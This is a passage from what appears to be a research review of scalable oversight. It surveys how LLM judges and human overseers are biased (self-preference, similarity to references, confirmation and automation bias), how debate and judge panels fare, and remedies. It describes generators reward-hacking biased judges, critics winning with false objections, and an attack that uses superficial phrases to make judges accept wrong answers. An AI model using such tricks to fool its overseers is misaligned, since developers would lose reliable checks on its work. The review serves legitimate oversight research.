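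Underrating is probably worse for the generator's training, since accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found this for checkers that made consistent mistakes on arithmetic. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, whereas consistently accepting some wrong ones caused anything from a plateau to a collapse in performance. However, the experiments had no critic trying to provoke wrongful rejections. A critic that learned to exploit an upward bias could make them increasingly frequent.

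### Resemblance to a reference answer

A language model acting as overseer often has to judge how similar two texts are, even though it has no factor of 0.5 in its code. For instance, when a developer has a reference answer, the overseer may have to decide whether the generator's answer means the same thing.

This mostly leads language models to reject correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared several graders on factual questions. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and classified 384 of them as correct or incorrect. Each grader gave every answer a score from 0 to 1, so a perfect grader would have 0 in both columns:

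| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average score withheld from correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with a reference | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Language model, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| BEM, a learned equivalence model | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS, a learned equivalence model | 0.32 | 0.16 |

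The language models were too strict, largely because the lists of reference answers were incomplete. The two models trained specifically to recognise equivalent answers instead mainly gave wrong answers too much credit. So knowing that the overseer compares answers with a reference is not enough to tell which player gains from its mistakes.

A language model was similarly strict on a legal benchmark in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where it compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which means it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

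Rule-based checkers can be stricter still. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. It also cites an analysis of a maths dataset in which over 38% of the responses a rule-based system had marked wrong were correct.

A reference does more harm when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked models to find errors in news summaries. When the models could see the original article, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of this gain. Models given only the reference were no better at telling good sentences from bad than models given neither. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

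A critic can exploit this by objecting that a summary does not match the reference. The objection may be true but irrelevant, because two good summaries can select different facts. An overseer that treats every difference as an error would uphold such objections, just as a CodeNames overseer with a factor above 1 would uphold false ones.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting answers that matched a reference without treating a mismatch as proof of an error. When an answer did not match, their grader consulted a note based on facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The score withheld from correct answers fell to 0.08, while wrong answers still received only 0.07. The grader retrieved the facts using the question alone, so the answer could not influence the evidence. A developer could retrieve evidence for a critic's objection in the same way, so that the critic could not choose evidence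 that favoured it.

An overseer may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models graded unreliably when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. When a substitute reference agreed with a model's beliefs, the model graded nearly as accurately as with the original. When a reference contradicts a model's beliefs, the direction of the error depends on what the model believes.

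### Resemblance to the overseer's own answers

Without a reference, an overseer has to rely on what it knows, and it may then favour answers like its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a metric of how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. If c_obs is their observed agreement and c_exp the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy, their similarity is

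κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. Adjusting for chance agreement matters because two accurate models often agree by both being right. κ is higher when the models choose the same wrong option than when they make different mistakes.

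Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, with no reference answers. Each judge tended to accept more answers from models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and the share of answers accepted. Part of this correlation could arise because more accurate models resemble the judges more. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for every judge.

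For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate without the answer options, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of the smaller model's wrong answers. The correlations alone do not distinguish wrongful acceptances from wrongful rejections, but this example points to wrongful acceptances.

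#### Own mistakes on objective tests

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured wrongful acceptances directly. Twelve models judged whether outputs met criteria that a program could check, such as passing a unit test or containing no commas. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues calculated

(share of its own failures that it passed) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passed)

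A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programs from LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts agreed with the tests, it was far more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in an unrelated model's. A model that misunderstands a task when writing a program may well misunderstand it the same way when judging one.

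The bias is not universal. Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 12B had ratios slightly below 1 on the same programs. On tests of simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

Pombal and colleagues also studied medical conversations, where they had to use a majority vote of five models as the reference. Self-preference there was stronger for criteria that describe faults than for those that describe merits. Deciding whether an answer has a named fault is much like ruling on an objection, so an overseer that wrote or might have written the answer may be especially prone to dismiss valid objections. On the simple instructions, judging criteria one at a time produced slightly more bias than judging them together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a model to explain away its own failure. Scoring each objection separately, as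 a developer might do to stop a critic from raising many false ones, could therefore slightly increase this bias.

#### Preference without a known right answer

Other studies of self-preference have to establish that a judge's favourite answer is not simply better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own responses with trusted scores for the same responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each medical judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so the preference evidently depends more on the answer than on the label, and hiding the names offers little protection.

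Using a different model as judge does not remove the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges preferred models from their own family, even though they never scored their own outputs. Similarity between the models may explain this, or judges may favour text that is familiar to them or that they would have been likely to write.

The preference can also extend to machine-written text in general. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine small models (up to about 12 billion parameters) to choose between human and model-written summaries of about 100 words. They counted a preference only if a model chose the same summary in both presentation orders. The models rarely chose the human summary. All but one chose the model-written summary more often when its wording overlapped less with the human one. Fang and colleagues did not independently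 rate the quality of the summaries, so some of these choices may have been right. But if the human summary was better, a judge that chose the model-written one undervalued good work that looked unfamiliar and overvalued weaker work that looked familiar.

An overseer whose text resembles the generator's will tend to share the generator's mistakes and dismiss valid objections to them, while one whose text resembles the critic's might find the critic's false objections natural. None of these studies measured whether overseers favour objections like those they would have raised themselves. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the generator, critic and overseer all came from the same model family, so any preference the overseer had for its own family could have helped either player.

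### Near misses that look right

An overseer can also accept a wrong answer because it closely resembles a right one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined programs that models had wrongly approved. The largest group of mistakes, 37%, involved bugs the models missed, such as a missing check for null values that the instructions explicitly requested. Such a program can differ from a correct one by a single line.

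The same study also found errors in the opposite direction. Some judges rejected correct programs for using parts of Java's standard library not shown in the code, or for reasons unrelated to correctness. If a critic made these complaints, the first would be a false objection and the second an irrelevant one.

Overall, model judges seem to accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But they also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

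The resemblance can be very superficial. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that uses single symbols or generic opening phrases that suggest careful reasoning. On average, these made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. The appearance of competence can mislead people too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote rulings for a Polish legal examination. The rulings cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points, yet at first they seemed legally valid even to the human jury.

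#### One altered sentence

Judges differ greatly in how much weight they give an altered sentence. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to rate, from 0 to 100, how similar in meaning two Wikipedia passages were when they were identical except for one sentence. The change was an inserted "not", an "and" swapped for "or", or a replaced name. Every model penalised the negation most and the swapped conjunction least.

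When passages of 15 to 19 sentences were paired with versions containing one negation, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a similarity score of 90 or higher, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. Aksoy and colleagues do not call either model wrong, since the passages are alike in most respects. But a high similarity score becomes a problem if a developer treats it as proof that an answer is correct. An overseer based on GPT-5.6 Sol that accepted anything scoring at least 90 would accept almost all of these negated passages, even if the negated sentence was the one that mattered.

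The scores also depend on the instructions. Gemma 4 gave passages with a negation an average score of 81. The average rose to 91 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of what each score range meant, and fell to 64 when they used a rubric that emphasised equivalence over shared topics. A fixed cut-off can therefore be lenient with one prompt and strict with another.

Scores rose with the length of the passage, so a generator could hide an error by surrounding it with correct sentences. A critic might help by quoting the altered sentence, so that the overseer compares two sentences instead of two long passages. Every model in the study gave much lower scores when the passage was a single sentence, averaging between 18 and 52 for the sentence and its negation. This kind of near miss is more like neglect than bias, because the overseer can recognise the difference once the critic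 has isolated it. A critic could expose the missing null check in a similar way, by giving an input that crashes the program. Pointing out the two sentences would not help if the overseer still considered them equivalent.

### Training against a built-in bias

Most of these studies measure an overseer's bias on fixed answers. To see whether a model in training would find and use such a bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into a language-model judge. The reward was

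J_biased = J_unbiased + α b

where J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if a second judge detects a certain feature in the output and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. As in CodeNames, the researchers could compare the flawed reward with one that lacked the added flaw. But they gave the generator no extra incentive to widen the gap.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. In separate runs, the judge favoured certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. The table shows the training step at which the model began to exploit each bias:

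| Feature the judge favoured | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Particular format | 301 | Not exploited |

In the six successful cases, the biased reward kept rising while the unbiased score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two exceptions involved features that rarely appeared in the model's answers to those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them.

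The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. Ordinary training then made the feature more common, which gave the model more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, so the model learned to exploit that bias last, but the bias did the most harm. Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

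A model can also discover a bias before it can reliably exploit it. When asked directly, the model produced the favoured format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On VerInstruct, it took longer to exploit the format bias after discovering it than it did with the other biases. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to this delay.

If the same pattern holds for similarity, a model should find such a bias early, because answers that resemble a correct one are often correct. The pattern might also hold for critics, since a critic that learns to find real flaws in CodeNames also learns to bluff. Both claims are extrapolations, because Wang and colleagues trained a generator, not a critic, and none of the biases they studied concerned similarity.

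A search found no study that trained a critic against an overseer with a similarity bias in natural language. Wang and colleagues' method could be adapted to run one. The overseer could grade summaries with the source article in view, both with and without a reference, and the critic could earn a reward whenever the overseer with the reference upheld an objection. Researchers could measure how often the critic attacked accurate sentences merely because they were missing from the reference, and check whether it did so more often as training went on.

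## Prior beliefs, shared errors and possible remedies

An overseer usually has prior beliefs when it judges an objection. It may believe that the generator tends to be right, or that a certain kind of program tends to fail. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and undervalue information that conflicts with them, makes an overseer too quick to uphold objections that fit its beliefs and too quick to dismiss those that don't. A programmer who distrusts recursion, in which a function calls itself, might uphold a vague complaint about a correct recursive function but dismiss a precise objection to a flawed loop.

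An overseer can reasonably take its prior beliefs into account. Suppose critics raise a certain objection three times as often against flawed programs as against correct ones. An overseer who thought the odds of a flaw were 1 to 4 should now put them at 3 to 4, a 43% chance, and accept the program. One who started at even odds should put them at 3 to 1, a 75% chance, and reject it. With confirmation bias, the belief counts twice, because it also changes how much weight the objection gets. The overseer might triple the odds when the objection fits its belief and barely raise them when it does not.

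A critic rewarded for persuasion could choose false objections that fit the overseer's beliefs. The generator can benefit from bias too, because people often assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who know that a model is right most of the time. They first reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none.

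Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and a model gets 75% right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the set. The person would score 47.5% by guessing on the rest and 82.5% by copying the model on them, beating the model without checking any of its reasoning. The 7.5-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the person knew and the model got wrong, so it would disappear once the model knew everything the person knew. On the copied questions, the person accepts right and wrong answers alike, so J is 0 and the verdicts could not train a generator.

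The message counts are only indirect evidence for this, since people may ask more about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from the questions about long stories. Participants did not have time to read those stories in full, so they would rarely have known an answer themselves, and copying cannot easily explain why they did well.

#### Two experiments with a fallible model

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Others first read model-written arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in an extended version of the paper that the two arguments made people more accurate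 when the model was wrong. Showing both sides therefore seems to help people accept valid objections, though not enough to do better than accepting all of the model's answers.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

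The group with this guidance got 73% of the questions right, and the group without it 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%, so the research did no better than that. The guidance reduced how far people moved towards GPT-4's right answers, but not how far they moved towards its wrong ones. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer.

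In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant decided that GPT-4 must be right after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer".

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so an increase in confidence is not always a mistake. But Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives to GPT-4's answer. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lower the log odds of wrong answers. Suppose research contradicts 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A contradiction should divide the odds by 3, and a search that finds none should multiply them by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. For wrong answers, the average change is then

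0.3 × ln(1/3) + 0.7 × ln(1.29) ≈ −0.15

The participants' average rose instead, which supports the diagnosis of confirmation bias. But it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. The result rests on only twelve wrong answers, some of which may have been unusually misleading.

### Debate in front of people who have already made up their minds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. They judged them again after either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim or a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. In both procedures, participants could question the models.

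Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptics became more accurate under both procedures, and debate's advantage over the adviser was not statistically significant for them.

An adviser that argued against a participant's first answer acted much like a critic whose objections go unanswered. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time. Those who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time, so false arguments succeeded about two thirds as often as valid ones.

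The next table shows how often participants changed their minds under each procedure. The figures for the single adviser include sessions in which it agreed with the participant.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected, single adviser | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Right answers abandoned, single adviser | Right answers abandoned, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (0–40%) | 53.6% | 61.5% | 40.7% | 11.8% |
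| Moderate (40–70%) | 46.5% | 50.0% | 35.6% | 20.2% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 41.9% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 13.1% |

Only the differences in abandoned answers were statistically significant. Adding an opponent therefore made false arguments less successful but did not reliably make valid ones more successful. After the debate, people kept two thirds of the wrong answers they had held with strong confidence.

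#### Less familiar topics and weaker models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about ten technologies that few people know much about. Each participant judged one pair of statements. In each of the five experiments, the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a false general belief. For example, someone who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

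A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Just over half of the gain from debate only brought participants up to 50%, the accuracy they would have reached by guessing.

The same debates had mixed effects on language models:

| Overseer | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
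| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with false beliefs | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with false beliefs | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 without a false belief was not quite statistically significant. When the model had a false belief, it became slightly less accurate after it was given the case against that belief.

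Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about model overseers. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched their participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the persona. People reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of the models that Carro and colleagues tested without false beliefs were still more accurate than people after the debate. They had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. The results with false beliefs are harder to interpret. Those models were prompted to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction, so it is a poor substitute for a person who actually holds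 the belief.

### Panels with independent and shared errors

If overseers have different biases, a majority vote may cancel some of them out. In the earlier calculation of penalties, an overseer upheld 80% of valid objections and 30% of false ones. If five such overseers make independent errors, a majority of them will uphold about 94% of valid objections and 16% of false ones. This widens the range of workable penalties from between 0.43 and 4 to between 0.19 and 16.

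Shared errors remove much of this benefit:

| False objections | Upheld by one overseer | Upheld by a majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers err independently | 30% | 16% |
| One fifth fool everyone; other errors are independent | 30% | 21% |
| Overseers share every error | 30% | 30% |
| Each objection convinces 60% of overseers, independently | 60% | 68% |

In the second row, even a panel of a thousand would uphold 20% of the false objections. A trained critic would learn to raise the ones that fool everyone, which would push the share upheld towards 100%. The last row shows that voting makes errors more likely when most overseers believe a false objection. The same applies when most overseers reject a valid one.

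#### Protection against a faulty minority

Many panels of language models average their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, point out that a single faulty judge can distort an average badly, for instance by giving every response the maximum score. They replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point z that minimises

Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

where yᵢ is the list of scores from judge i and the bars denote distance. With only one score per judge, this is the ordinary median. If five judges give scores of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 0, the average is 3.4 but the median is 4.

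Acharya and colleagues tested 13 judges on three datasets. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, a panel of three judges totalling 38 billion parameters outperformed a single model with 675 billion. The geometric median can therefore protect against a minority of overseers that uphold false objections or dismiss valid ones.

This protection requires the corrupted judges to be a minority. No way of combining scores can avoid that requirement without further assumptions, because a corrupted majority could imitate any result. The main analysis also assumes that judges err independently. If γ is the correlation between their errors, N judges reduce the random error of an average only as much as

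N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges would. Acharya and colleagues consider correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 typical for language models. At 0.5, thirteen judges are worth fewer than two independent ones.

#### A blind spot that survives the vote

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how shared errors affect training. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer that a judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

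One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, it answered 94% of them correctly.

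To confirm the cause, they copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals of former states when all twelve answers earned a reward, and 90% when none did. Its overall rate of "I don't know" barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the difference.

A majority vote of five strict judges did not help. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and models trained on its verdicts lost 85% to 95% of the category. In a comparison of four judges from different developers, 76% to 88% of the right answers rejected by any one judge were also rejected by at least two of the other three. The geometric median would not have helped either, because the majority of judges were wrong.

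These results are stronger evidence than any described earlier that wrongful rejections make a generator overly cautious. The judges ruled on answers without a critic, but a critic that repeatedly convinced judges with the same false objection to one kind of answer could plausibly have a similar effect.

Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, developers count how many of the model's consistent answers of each kind the judge rejects. This check can reveal the problem but not fix it. They also tried replacing the judge with the model's own majority answer across 32 samples. The models then scored about as well on new questions as models trained on an answer key, and refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. However, this method rewards a model's confident mistakes, and the developer needs some known answers to decide how much agreement to require.

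#### Varied panels and confident judges

Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that a varied jury may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' results offer some support. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from several models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

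The likely reason is conformity. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the majority's view 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was alone in being wrong switched 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, lone correct judges switched less often (18.7%) than lone incorrect ones (25.8%). The judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

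Voting made people's judgments only slightly more accurate. Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after the debate and a vote, but individual judgments in the same experiments were already about 61% accurate after the debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident human raters. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. Discarding less confident judgments would help the developer decide which verdicts to trust, but it would not make anyone better at judging objections. Confidence is also least useful where a bias has inflated it, as happened for GPT-4's wrong answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

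### A bias that most people share

Tzfati and Juan V, who ran the CodeNames experiment, think critiques cannot fix a bias that most people share. Their results support this for biases that affect the comparison used to settle an objection. But some participants in both debate studies gave up false beliefs when they saw new evidence, so critiques may help with widely shared false beliefs, even if they cannot correct a faulty comparison.

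Irving (2025) discusses a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Theoretical models of debate start from a long checking procedure, M, that consults a person on simple questions. M typically breaks a problem into a tree of smaller ones, with the questions for the person at the ends of the branches. Running M in full would be impractical, so a debate skips most of the steps. Irving considers the case in which people make only a limited number of errors, but nobody knows which answers are wrong.

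To see why the location matters, suppose M contains 1,000 simple questions and people get 10 of them wrong. A question chosen at random has a 1% chance of producing an error, but a dishonest player who could predict the errors might steer every debate to one of them. If the errors were scattered independently and the protocol settled each point by taking the majority answer from three different questions, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. False objections would then succeed less often and valid ones more often.

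Such a protocol could handle an error that everyone makes, as long as it affects few questions, whereas the members of a panel would all give the same wrong answer. But if people misjudge a whole class of questions, all three answers may be wrong. The biased overseer in CodeNames is closer to this case, since it underrates half of the bad words. Irving's approach therefore answers Tzfati and Juan V for rare errors, but not for a bias that affects a whole class of questions.

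Other work from UK AISI acknowledges this limit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions for debate to work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that debate may fail on tasks without clear criteria because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to set ε, the parameter in the post's assumption about human error. A developer could estimate the error rate with planted objections. But if most people share a bias, whoever decides which planted objections are valid may share it too, and the test would then count biased verdicts as correct.
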